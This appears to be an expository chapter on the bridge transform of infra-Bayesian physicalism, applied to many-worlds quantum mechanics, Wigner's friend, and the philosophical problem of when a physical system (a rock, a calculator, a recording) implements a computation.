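In the example with thirty-two policies, the agent saw 0 or 1 at random, and the world had to run the agent's code only on the observation that occurred. The equations of quantum mechanics don't select one result of a measurement, and physicists have disagreed for about a century about what happens to the other results. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (early 2024), Gergely Szűcs used the bridge transform to ask which copies of an agent a quantum world realizes when the copies have made different observations.

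### States, observables and branches

The state of a quantum system assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of a set of perfectly distinguishable possibilities. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. The simplest system, a qubit, has two possibilities, 0 and 1. If both have amplitude 1/√2, the qubit is in an equal superposition of them. Between measurements, the state changes only in reversible ways that keep the sum of the squares at 1. Physicists call this unitary evolution.

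An observable is a quantity that one could measure. The simplest kind has the value yes or no, depending on whether the system is found in a particular state v. The Born rule gives the probability of each answer. For real amplitudes, we multiply each amplitude of the system by the corresponding amplitude of v, add the products and square the sum to get the probability of yes. For the qubit in the equal superposition, the answer to "is it 0?" is yes with probability ½, and the answer to "is it in the equal superposition?" is yes with probability 1. No single measurement gives both answers, and quantum mechanics gives no joint distribution for them. Two observables related in this way are called noncommuting.

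It is hard to say what the state describes. As *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) points out, the state of a carbon atom typically leaves its position indefinite, yet every measurement of the position has a definite result. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state collapses at a measurement, which means that it jumps to a state matching one of the results, with a probability given by the Born rule. In the many-worlds interpretation, the observer joins the superposition and the state never collapses. Each part of the superposition is a branch, with its own result and its own copy of the observer.

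### An agent inside the quantum system

The agent in Szűcs's model consists of a policy and a memory tape, and everything else is its environment. At each step, the tape records an observation of the environment, along with the action that the policy chooses in response. The environment then changes in a way that depends on the action. Both operations are reversible, so the agent and its environment evolve together as one quantum system without collapse. If the environment is in a superposition, the tape becomes part of that superposition.

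Γ is again the set of policies, and the agent is totally uncertain about its own policy. A physical state lists a result for every observable of the whole system, including the agent, at every time step. Given a policy, the Born rule fixes the distribution of each observable separately. The hypothesis allows every joint distribution with these marginals.

Kosoy, who contributed several of the core ideas, considers this a natural choice because quantum mechanics does not specify the joint distribution of noncommuting observables. A more definite assumption could also undermine the result. If the results of different observables were independent, for example, every observable whose distribution depends on one of the agent's responses would act as another noisy lamp. There are infinitely many such observables, so the overlap between policies would shrink to 0. The world would then be certain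 to realize the agent's response to every history with a positive Born probability, however small.

The hypothesis leaves more open than Kosoy's reason requires. Quantum mechanics gives a joint distribution for two observables that can be measured together. Their joint measurement is itself an observable, so it is on the list, but the hypothesis doesn't require its result to match those listed for the two separately. Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that, for any system with more than two distinguishable possibilities, no list can make every joint result match the separate ones.

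Definition 1.1 requires a finite Φ, but there are infinitely many observables. Szűcs therefore takes a finite set of them, applies the transform and discards the physical state, which leaves a belief about policies and manifest sets. Adding observables makes the physical state more detailed, so by refinement (Proposition 2.10) this belief can only narrow. The final belief is the intersection of the beliefs for all finite sets of observables. It still has members of full mass, such as those in which the world realizes every response.

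### The probability that a history is missing

The world realizes a history if it contains a copy of the agent that saw this history and responded to it. Under the liberal transform, the upper probability that the world realizes a given history is always 1, as it is for any program, so it is not useful here. Szűcs therefore studies U, the upper probability that the agent follows a given policy and the history is not realized. For an agent that follows the policy, 1 − U is the smallest probability with which the world realizes the history.

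Let p be the probability of the history under collapse. It makes no difference whether the state collapses after every observation or only once at the end, because the tape keeps the whole record. If the two accounts agreed exactly, the history would be missing with upper probability

U = 1 − p.

This is Claim 4.15, which is false. Claim 4.17, which is also false, is that there is only one copy of the agent. Under this claim, if neither of two histories is the beginning of the other, the upper probability that at least one of them is missing is 1.

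### One qubit and two actions

The smallest counterexample has a single observation. The environment is a qubit in the equal superposition, and the agent observes whether it is 0 or 1 and responds with action a or b. The actions have no effect on the qubit. There are four policies, which we name by the response to 0 followed by the response to 1. There are also four possible records, such as 0a for having seen 0 and done a. After the observation, the amplitudes are as follows:

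| | 0a | 0b | 1a | 1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy aa | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| policy ab | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |
| policy ba | 0 | 1/√2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| policy bb | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 |
| the state v | 3/√12 | −1/√12 | 1/√12 | 1/√12 |

If the agent follows aa, then under collapse it sees 0 with probability ½, so the history in which it sees 0 is missing with probability ½. The bridge transform gives the same answer if the tape is the only observable. Half the time the tape shows 0a, which realizes the response to 0. Otherwise it shows 1a, which leaves that response undetermined.

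Now we add the observable for whether the whole system, including the tape, is in the state v. Under either aa or ab, the products of the amplitudes add up to 4/√24, so the probability of a yes is 16/24 = 2/3. Under ba and bb, the products cancel, so a yes is impossible. By the support bound of Proposition 2.7, a manifest set that goes with a yes can't contain ba or bb. The remaining policies, aa and ab, both respond to 0 with a, so the response to 0 is realized whenever the answer is yes. Under aa, the probability of a no is 1/3, so U is at most 1/3, whereas Claim 4.15 implies that it is ½.

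The exact value is even smaller, because other observables distinguish the policies better. The best observable for distinguishing aa from ba leaves an overlap of 1 − √3/2, about 0.134. Another distinguishes aa from bb without error, so these two policies never share a manifest set. The response to 0 is unrealized only if the manifest set contains ba or bb, so U is at most 1 − √3/2. A general lower bound proved below shows that U equals this value.

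No one has to measure any of these observables. Testing whether a person and their surroundings are in the state v would be hopeless, but the hypothesis still includes a result for that test, and the result carries information about what the agent would have done after another observation.

Szűcs notes that Claim 4.15 seems to hold in the limit of many possible actions. The observable in the example is consistent with this. With k actions instead of two, the corresponding observable limits U to (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 9/19 (about 0.47) for ten actions and approaches ½ as k grows. This obstacle to agreement therefore disappears in the limit, though other observables might still prevent agreement.

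### Two copies of the agent

The same qubit disproves Claim 4.17. Szűcs uses an observable with three possible results, whose probabilities depend on the policy:

| Result | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| second | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| third | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

An agent that follows aa always produces the first result. If the world does not realize both of the agent's responses, the manifest set must contain another policy besides aa. It can't contain bb, which never produces the first result, so it must contain ab or ba. The constant map to ab limits the mass on manifest sets that contain ab to ¼, and the constant map to ba does the same for ba. The probability that at least one response is missing is therefore at most ½, whereas in a world with a single copy of the agent it would have to be 1.

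So with probability at least ½, the world contains both a copy of the agent that saw 0 and a copy that saw 1. The exact value of U gives a stronger bound. Each response is missing with probability at most 0.134, so both copies exist with probability at least 1 − 2 × 0.134 = 0.732.

### Bounds from the Born rule

Although exact agreement fails, the collapse probability still limits U from both sides. Let p now be the collapse probability of any set of histories, and let U be the upper probability that the agent follows the policy and the world realizes none of them. Theorem 4.19 states that

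1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) ≤ U ≤ 1 − p.

The upper bound comes from reading the tape and ignoring every other observable. The hypothesis then has the form of an ordinary environment, so Proposition 4.1 gives the largest manifest sets, and the histories are missing with upper probability exactly 1 − p. Adding the other observables can only lower this probability.

For the lower bound, we compare the agent's policy y with a policy y′ that behaves differently on every history in the set but otherwise acts the same. The part of the state where none of these histories occurred is the same under both policies and has total squared amplitude 1 − p. In the rest of the state the tapes hold different records, so the inner product of the two states is 1 − p. This means that no measurement can give outcome distributions with a total variation distance larger than √(1 − (1 − p)²), so for every observable the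 two distributions overlap by at least the left side of the theorem. Because the joint distribution is unrestricted, we can combine parts of these overlaps into one contribution with that mass and attach the manifest set {y, y′} to it. Any map either deletes this mass or leaves it on y or y′, and both policies allow it.

| Collapse probability p | U is at least | U is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
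| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The bounds are loose for rare histories. The world might realize a history with p = 0.01 with probability at least 0.14, fourteen times its collapse probability. This looseness hardly matters for extremely unlikely events. If an agent makes a thousand fair measurements, the probability of seeing 0 at most 400 times or at least 600 times is less than one in a billion. The theorem then gives an upper probability of more than 0.9999 that no copy of the agent has such a record. Szűcs calls the model statistically consistent with the Copenhagen interpretation in this sense.

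The theorem also holds for histories that stop early, but for these the model differs from collapse in another way. Under collapse, a partial history occurs exactly when one of its continuations does. In the model, the upper probability that all of a partial history's continuations are missing can be higher than the upper probability that the history itself is missing. Szűcs loosely describes this as branches "disappearing".

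The model is more optimistic than collapse about a selfish agent's losses, because such an agent counts only its best realized history. In the qubit example, an agent that loses 1 unless it sees a 0 has an expected loss of 0.134, compared with 0.5 under collapse. If the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other, then over a long time the best achievable losses under the two accounts converge, and a policy that is nearly optimal under one is nearly optimal under the other.

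### Wigner's friend

A thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner distinguishes the model from collapse more sharply. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle in the equal superposition, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. In the version Szűcs adapts from Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner, the friend also chooses an action, a or b, after seeing the result. Wigner's measurement has four results, a+, a−, b+ and b−. The letter indicates the friend's action, and the sign indicates whether the two records for that action have amplitudes of equal or opposite sign.

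If the friend does b whatever she sees, the laboratory ends up in the state b+, and Wigner is certain to find b+. But a friend who believes that her observation collapsed the state expects Wigner to find b+ or b− with probability ½ each.

The disagreement can change what the friend should do. Suppose her loss is 0 if Wigner finds b+, 10 if he finds b−, and 1 if he finds a+ or a−. If she believes in collapse, always doing b has an expected loss of 5, so she should always do a and lose 1. Without collapse, always doing b gives her a loss of 0. The bridge transform gives the same result as the second calculation. When p is 1, both bounds in Theorem 4.19 are 0, so the world certainly realizes the copy of Wigner that finds b+.

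### Comparison with other interpretations

Szűcs regards the model as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, because several copies of the agent can exist without collapse. Kosoy, in a later review of the article, placed the model between the existing interpretations. In her view, the Copenhagen interpretation gives probabilities for what an agent observes, but no way to compute expected utility if the agent cares about anything else. The many-worlds interpretation describes things that nobody observes, but she sees no rule in it for the probability of an observation, unless the Copenhagen rule is added. An agent could instead define its utility directly on quantum states, but if it didn't start out knowing quantum mechanics, it couldn't translate its values into that form, a step it doesn't need if its values concern which programs the world runs.

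The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds definite particle positions, which the quantum state guides. According to *The problem of quantum correlations and the totalitarian principle* (2019), it explains the Born rule by how the particles and the quantum potential that guides them started out, which makes results occur with the right frequencies. Kosoy objects that observations would have to depend on positions alone, and that the theory conflicts with relativity by requiring a preferred frame of reference. Szűcs's model treats all observables alike, and Szűcs expects it to extend naturally to relativistic physics, though the article doesn't do this.

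The model assumes the Born rule for every observable and derives which copies of the agent must exist. It does not explain why the rule holds. *The problem of quantum correlations and the totalitarian principle* argues that attempts to derive the rule from simpler assumptions, including attempts by supporters of many worlds, are almost circular when they already assume the standard mathematical description of measurements. Szűcs avoids this criticism by not attempting a derivation.

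Kosoy summarizes the result as a world in which only some branches are realized, according to a well-defined probability distribution. If decoherence holds, meaning that branches no longer interfere with one another, every copy of the agent should find that any statistical test it can run confirms the Copenhagen probabilities in the limit. This goes beyond the theorem, which under the liberal transform shows only that most of the copies with very unlikely records need not exist. Concluding that they don't exist requires the conservative transform.

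Kosoy cautions that the result still needs rechecking for that version, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced a year later. The qubit example suggests that repeating the proofs will not be enough. With the tape as the only observable, the conservative transform makes the response to 0 unrealized with probability exactly ½ for an agent that follows aa. If we add the observable for v, the probability is at most 1/3. No full-mass contribution in which the agent follows aa satisfies both conditions, so Szűcs's intersection over finite sets of observables no longer works. The conservative version needs another way to combine the transforms for these sets, perhaps a limit as the set of observables grows.

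The model also keeps the boundary between agent and environment that infra-Bayesian physicalism was meant to remove. Szűcs says this is because it is a toy model, and sketches a more realistic one in which Γ includes the calculations of physics, such as a program that checks a digit of some quantity in a quantum field theory. That model would have to derive the connection between the agent's policy and the world from an account of how the agent came to exist, which nobody has formalized.

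### Objections from readers

One reader asked how probability distributions could be rich enough to represent interference, which ordinary random processes lack. Kosoy replied that no theorem rules out a probabilistic representation of quantum mechanics, and that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation provides one. Bell's inequality rules out only local representations, in which no influence travels faster than light. As far as she knew, Bell's argument does not cover the model, which uses sets of distributions and allows several worlds at once. She thought the model might therefore be local in some sense, but had no strong reason to believe it is.

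Another reader disputed her account of the rival interpretations, arguing that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about what either of them measures. On this view, the Copenhagen interpretation is consistent if we treat it as a tool for predicting observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* traces similar views to the 1920s. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the friend who has to choose between a and b still needs to know which state to use for her prediction, because the two candidate states lead to different choices.

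The same reader argued that many worlds needs no invented "degree of reality" because the Born rule already assigns a weight to each part of a superposition, although it is less clear how to weight branches that have separated through decoherence. Szűcs's model relies on the Born rule just as heavily, but it also defines when a copy of the agent exists. Under that definition, the weight of a branch limits, but does not determine, the probability that the world realizes the copy in that branch.

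## A rock, a calculator and a recording

Szűcs's result about branches depends on a definition of when a world runs an agent's code. Philosophers have long looked for such a definition, and they call this the problem of implementation. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, call it "notoriously difficult" to say what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Much of the difficulty comes from an argument that even a rock runs every program. If that argument is right, every world runs every program, and there is nothing for the bridge transform to determine.

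### Putnam's rock

On the simplest account, a physical system runs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that both follow the same sequence. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that this condition rules out almost nothing. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the argument step by step before replying to it.

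Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines with a finite number of states and a table that gives the state following each one. One example is a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching it. He groups the rock's states during the first minute as s₁, those during the second as s₂, and so on up to s₇. These groups don't overlap, because no state repeats. He then defines physical state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Over the seven minutes the rock goes through abababa while the automaton goes through ABABABA, so on the simplest account the rock runs the automaton.

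The method works for any other sequence too, because we group the minutes only after working out what the automaton does. If it went through ACDBACD, we would group s₁ with s₅, s₂ with s₆ and s₃ with s₇. The rock provides only distinguishable minutes, and we have to do the calculation ourselves to label them. For example, if the automaton tested whether a 100-digit number is prime, we couldn't label the rock's last minute "prime" or "not prime" until we had tested the number.

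Putnam directed the argument against functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right functional organization, such as that of a certain automaton. If implementing some automaton were enough for a mind, a rock would have one. John Searle argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. As *Review of Physical Computation* explains, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes limited pancomputationalism, the claim that every physical system performs some computation, from unlimited pancomputationalism, the claim that every physical system performs every computation. Putnam's and Searle's arguments lead to the unlimited version.

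One response is to accept that computation exists only in our descriptions. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009) attributes this anti-realist view to Searle and Chalmers. The attribution to Chalmers is hard to reconcile with his claim that implementation is "perfectly objective".

### Counterfactuals and components

Chalmers agrees that the rock goes through the labelled sequence but denies that this is enough to implement the automaton. The system must be such that it would reliably go from a to b, however it had come to be in a. A slightly different environment at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state belonging to neither group. The automaton's table may also contain transitions that don't occur on this run, such as one from C to D. An implementation would make that transition if it were in C, but Putnam's labelling doesn't determine which of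 the rock's states count as C.

Chalmers then repaired the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock steps through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock states with the states that the automaton goes through from its starting state. If some state of the automaton hasn't come up, we set the dial to 2 and label the clock states starting from the missing one, and so on until we have used every state. All the required transitions are now reliable, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since their states form sequences that never branch.

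Inputs add branches to the computation, so the system must also be set up to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. But a system that keeps a record of all its inputs can still count as implementing a computation too easily. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests the number for primality and then outputs 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and an input record, we can label its states so that it implements the second. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive".

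Chalmers's solution is to require internal structure. The states of a combinatorial-state automaton have several components, like the squares on the tape of a Turing machine. Each component has to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions have to interact as the table prescribes for every combination of component states. A rock will almost certainly fail this test. A false implementation is still possible if every region copies the contents of all the regions at each step, but with three regions this system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks this system should not count as an implementation either. He suggests also requiring causal relevance, or a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to state either requirement exactly.

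Mechanistic accounts start from such requirements. For Piccinini, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate internal states according to a rule. On this account, a rock does not compute because it has no parts with that function. *The Physical Signature of Computation*, his later work with the physicist Neal Anderson, returns to mappings but sets a stricter condition that the physical states must carry neither more nor less information about the evolving computation than the computational states to which we map them.

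Putnam's rock seems to break this condition because its physical states carry too much information. The physical state s₃ shows how far the run has got, which the computational state A doesn't. An input record breaks the condition in the same way, because it preserves a machine's whole past, while the machine's current state may no longer contain most of it. In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Miłkowski, himself a mechanist, writes that the book's discussion has made him less optimistic about including mechanisms in a physical account of computation.

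None of this guarantees that a system runs only one program. Shagrir argues that, under existing theories of implementation, a single system can implement several complex automata at once, and so might have several minds if computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts this possibility and proposes assigning a mind to a system together with an automaton, rather than to the system alone.

### The rock under the transform

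Kosoy and Appel did not apply the bridge transform to Putnam's rock, but its result follows from Definition 1.1. The transform concerns a whole described world rather than an object in it, so we let the physical states describe only the rock. Let P be a program that outputs 1 if a certain 100-digit number is prime and 0 if it isn't, and let the agent be totally uncertain which. Geology takes the same course in either case:

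| Output of P | Rock in the last minute | Putnam's label for that minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s₇ | not prime |
| 1 | s₇ | prime |

The rock's distributions for the two outputs are identical, so their overlap is 1. The liberal transform therefore allows a probability of 1 that P is not running, though it never rules out that P is running. Under the conservative transform, P is certainly not running.

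Fixed labels only rename the physical states, which does not change the result of the transform. Putnam's labels depend on the output of P as well as on the state of the rock, so they are not just new names for the rock's states. If we put these labels in the physical state anyway, the rows of the table become disjoint and P is certainly realized. That would be the right answer for a world in which someone had tested the number and written the label on the rock, because the writing would contain the output. The same would be true if the label were written on any other surface.

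The same reasoning covers the cases that gave Chalmers trouble. A clock and a dial run the same way whatever the automaton would do, and a record of the inputs contains those inputs whatever the answer is. The machine that triples in size only copies strings. We have to run the automaton ourselves to label any of these systems, so none of them has to realize the program.

The transform also distinguishes the machine that always outputs 0 from the prime tester that discards its answer and then outputs 0. The tester's memory holds the answer for a while, so the tester's history varies with P, while the simple machine's history doesn't, with or without the record. We need physical states that include the memory to find this difference, because the two machines' outputs are the same.

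These counterfactuals differ in kind from Chalmers's. He keeps the automaton's table fixed and considers other physical states or inputs. With the transform, we suppose that the program had a different output and compare what the physical world would be like. A clock can satisfy all of Chalmers's conditionals for an automaton without inputs, because they concern only how the clock's own states follow one another.

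### The calculator

Suppose someone enters 7×9 into a calculator with a two-digit display, and the agent has no idea what the product is. There are 100 computational universes, one for each number from 00 to 99. A reliable calculator would show a different number in each, so only one universe fits whatever it shows, and the program is realized. Kosoy gave Filan a similar example, in which a number is about to appear on a computer screen. The person at the screen doesn't know the number but knows that it will be the program's output, and this connection identifies the program as running.

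If the calculator's last digit is broken and the display shows only a 6, ten universes fit, and the world contains the fact that the product is in the sixties. The transform gives a number, whereas Chalmers's definition gives only a yes or a no, and he leaves open whether the transitions must occur in all situations or "perhaps most". If a machine that tests for primality is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the number is prime, the overlap is 0.002 and the program is realized with probability at least 0.998.

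The two accounts differ more over calculations that nobody runs. For Chalmers, a calculator implements its automaton partly because it would multiply 8 by 6 if someone entered 8×6. Under the transform, a calculator on which someone enters only 7×9 realizes only that product, apart from anything the agent already knows. Removing a circuit that this calculation doesn't use wouldn't change what the calculator realizes.

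This partly answers a problem that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989 and that Chalmers mentions without trying to solve. It seems implausible that blocking an idle part of a machine could end a conscious experience, yet the machine may no longer satisfy all the conditionals. Under the transform, parts that serve only other inputs don't matter, but parts that would have acted if this program's output had been different do. Suppose a lamp lights if P outputs 1, P in fact outputs 0, and someone has cut the lamp's wire. The lamp is dark, as it would be with the wire intact, but now it would be dark for either output, so it no longer shows that the world runs P. The machine's memory still holds the output, and we would have to disable everything that could differ with the output before P might be unrealized. Even so, the result depends on parts that do nothing during the actual run.

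### Tables, recordings and algorithms

Everyone except a defender of Putnam's argument agrees about the rock and the calculator. The accounts differ on cases where the results are present without the process that usually produces them.

| Case | Certainly realized under the transform | Run according to Chalmers and the mechanists |
|---|---|---|
| a printed table of calculated results | yes | no |
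| a table that someone filled in by tossing coins | no | no |
| a replayed recording of a computer's run | yes | no |
| a machine using another algorithm for the same function | yes, if the agent knows that the two agree | no |

The entries in the middle column follow from Definition 1.1 and are not claims by Kosoy or Appel. For the last column, Chalmers explicitly discusses recordings and large tables. The other verdicts there follow from his requirement that components interact or from the mechanists' requirement of working parts.

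Each entry in the printed table would have been different if the corresponding output had been different, so the table realizes every product it lists, even those nobody looks up. A calculator would have to compute them all to realize as many. Chalmers considers a giant table that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. He thinks his definition for simple automata with inputs may count it as an implementation, and finds it "troubling" that an infinite table might be as conscious as a person. His component account excludes such a table, and a mechanist would exclude it because nothing on a printed page operates on anything else. Ogren's examples suggest that tables should count, since he treats 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid as a way for the world to contain the product.

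Suppose someone answers ten primality questions by tossing a coin for each. All ten answers are correct with probability 1/1,024, and the page is then identical to one printed by a computer. But the coins would have fallen the same way whatever the correct answers were, so the page doesn't have to realize any of the ten programs. If someone checks the answers and keeps the page only if all ten are right, a page that is kept does realize the programs, because keeping it depended on their outputs. The transform's result therefore depends on how the marks came to be there, and in this respect it resembles the causal accounts more than the table of verdicts suggests.

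A recording gets this dependence from the run it records. If P had output something else, the tape would hold something else, so P is still realized under a hypothesis that describes only the tape and its player. In a world that also includes the original run, the replay adds nothing, since the transform doesn't count repetitions. Chalmers holds that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does but would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have responded to different inputs.

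Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this use of counterfactuals. He argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually goes through. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's. A rock and a recording would then both implement the trace. For Chalmers, neither implements the automaton. The transform counts the recording, but not the rock, as running the program, because what is on the tape varies with what the program does, while for the rock only the labels given to its states vary.

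A live calculator still differs from a recording if we don't know what someone will ask it. Suppose a random draw selects one of 100 multiplications. If a calculator then works out the selected one, each product is realized with probability at least 0.01. If a player instead replays a recording of the run for 7×9 after every draw, that product is certainly realized and the other 99 don't have to be. Being able to respond to different inputs therefore affects the probability that each program runs, but only when we don't know the input.

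Different algorithms for the same function are harder to tell apart. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and so does multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. An agent that knows the two methods always give the same answer will conclude that a machine using either one realizes both programs. Chalmers and the mechanists would distinguish the two machines by their parts and how those parts interact.

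We can recover some of this difference by adding programs for intermediate results. Halfway through, the machine that adds one number at a time holds 1,275, the sum of the numbers up to 50. The machine that multiplies never holds this number, so only the first machine has to realize the program for it. Intermediate results don't always help, though. The multiplying machine holds 10,100 before halving it, but anyone who knows that this is twice the final sum will find that the adding machine realizes the program for it too.

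The manifest set records which outputs the world fixes, but not the order in which events happened or what caused them. Even a complete list of intermediate results would therefore not recover the process. A sheet of paper with every partial sum contains the same facts as the adding machine, whether the sums are printed in order or in reverse.

Kosoy accepts at least part of this indifference. Filan asked her to compare a quantum world that simulates a classical one with a classical world that simulates a quantum one. She replied that a physicalist agent's preferences can't really distinguish them, because it cares only about which computations run and what they output, not how they are physically implemented. But a simulation is still a process, so someone could agree with her about simulations and object to the printed table. The objection matters most for people who think running a program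 can be enough for an experience. They would have to say whether printing the final state of a simulated brain is also enough. Alternatively, they could add a program for each intermediate state, but then they would have to accept a printout of all those states as enough.

### Hypotheses made to fit

Definition 1.1 applies to any hypothesis, even a contrived one. Let Θ be the hypothesis that a crack in the rock runs left if P outputs 0 and right if P outputs 1. The crack then shows P's output as a reliable lamp would, and P is certainly realized. We can write such a hypothesis for any rock and any program, so Putnam's argument seems to apply again, with hypotheses in place of labels.

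Putnam's labels fit whatever the rock does, but the hypothesis Θ can be wrong, because anyone who has worked out P can use Θ to predict the direction of the crack. Suppose we have 20 one-bit programs whose outputs nobody knows yet, and 20 cracks, each equally likely to run either way. If we decide in advance which direction stands for which output, the cracks have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 outputs, whereas a good calculator will match them all.

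We could still wait until we know the outputs and then write a hypothesis that fits every crack, but it would need one extra bit per crack to state which direction stands for 1. In ordinary Bayesian terms, a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would reduce its weight by a factor of 2²⁰, which cancels what it gains by predicting the 20 cracks. The hypothesis that a calculator shows the correct answer doesn't need these extra bits, so it keeps the whole gain from its predictions. It also applies to the next program, whose output is still unknown.

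So the prior over hypotheses is much of the reason the rock is excluded. If the contrived hypothesis has a weight of one in a million and ordinary geology has the rest, averaging their transforms gives a lower probability of one in a million that P is realized. An agent that loses 10 if P runs then expects to lose about 0.00001 under the conservative transform. Under the liberal transform, it expects to lose 10 with or without the contrived hypothesis.

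The 2021 article doesn't define this prior, but Kosoy told Filan that it would not be hard to construct. She suggested adapting Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, by replacing ordinary computers with machines that can consult an outside source of answers. This source would represent Knightian uncertainty.

A simplicity prior protects less well against short programs, because they take few bits to describe. It still takes many bits to single out one crack in one rock in the vocabulary of physics, just as it does to make the laws of nature depend on a towel over a camera. Some critics of Putnam object that his states a and b are unnatural combinations. Chalmers declined to use this objection because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and thought that having a mind could be an objective matter only if there were one. A simplicity prior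 replaces this line with degrees of simplicity. These depend on the language in which agents write their hypotheses, so two agents that use very different languages could still disagree about the rock until they had enough evidence.

### Outputs that could not have been different

Choosing a good prior does not explain what it would mean for a program's output to be different. Since 7×9 is 63 in every possible situation, there is no fact about what a calculator would display if 7×9 were 62. Yet Θ has to pair the computational universe in which 7×9 is 62 with some physical state.

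Putnam complained that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replied that his own conditionals don't, because they cover every situation in which the system is in a given state. That reply doesn't work here, because no physical situation changes the product.

The choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the result. Suppose a hypothesis fully describes the calculator's wiring and the laws of physics, which together lead to a display of 63. If we hold the wiring and the laws fixed in every computational universe, the display never varies and the program is not realized, just as with the rock. If we instead let the display follow the product, the program is realized. Ogren's grid has the same problem. If a physical state lists the occupied positions, all seven rows of nine are full in every computational universe, and the world need not contain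 the product. To get Ogren's answer, the number of objects has to vary with the product, even though anyone with the list could count them.

The best reply is that Θ describes someone's beliefs, not impossible worlds. When we suppose that the output is 62, we only restrict those beliefs, as we do in any other counterfactual about a program. Someone who hasn't worked out the product can expect the display to show 62 if the product is 62, and they don't have to imagine any change in arithmetic to do so.

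The remaining case is the agent that knows the wiring and the laws but not the product. Such an agent usually doesn't know what the display will show either, because it would have to calculate what the circuit does. We can therefore add to R a program S that simulates the circuit, and let the display depend on the output of S. Ogren suggests something similar for cellular automata, where different physical histories correspond to different answers about how the automaton evolves. If the agent can prove that the circuit multiplies correctly, it knows that S and the program for 7×9 have the same output, and the display realizes both.

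For the rock, S would simulate geology, and we know of no proof that connects it with a primality test. Once an agent had worked out that the rock ends in s₇ and that the number is prime, it could trivially prove that one holds exactly when the other does. But it would then already know the output of P, so P would be realized in every world it considered, with or without a rock. The connections that matter are therefore those the agent can establish before it knows the outputs. An agent that has the circuit diagram but neither a proof nor a record of correct answers can be sure only that the world runs S. For all it knows, the calculator no more computes the product than the rock does.
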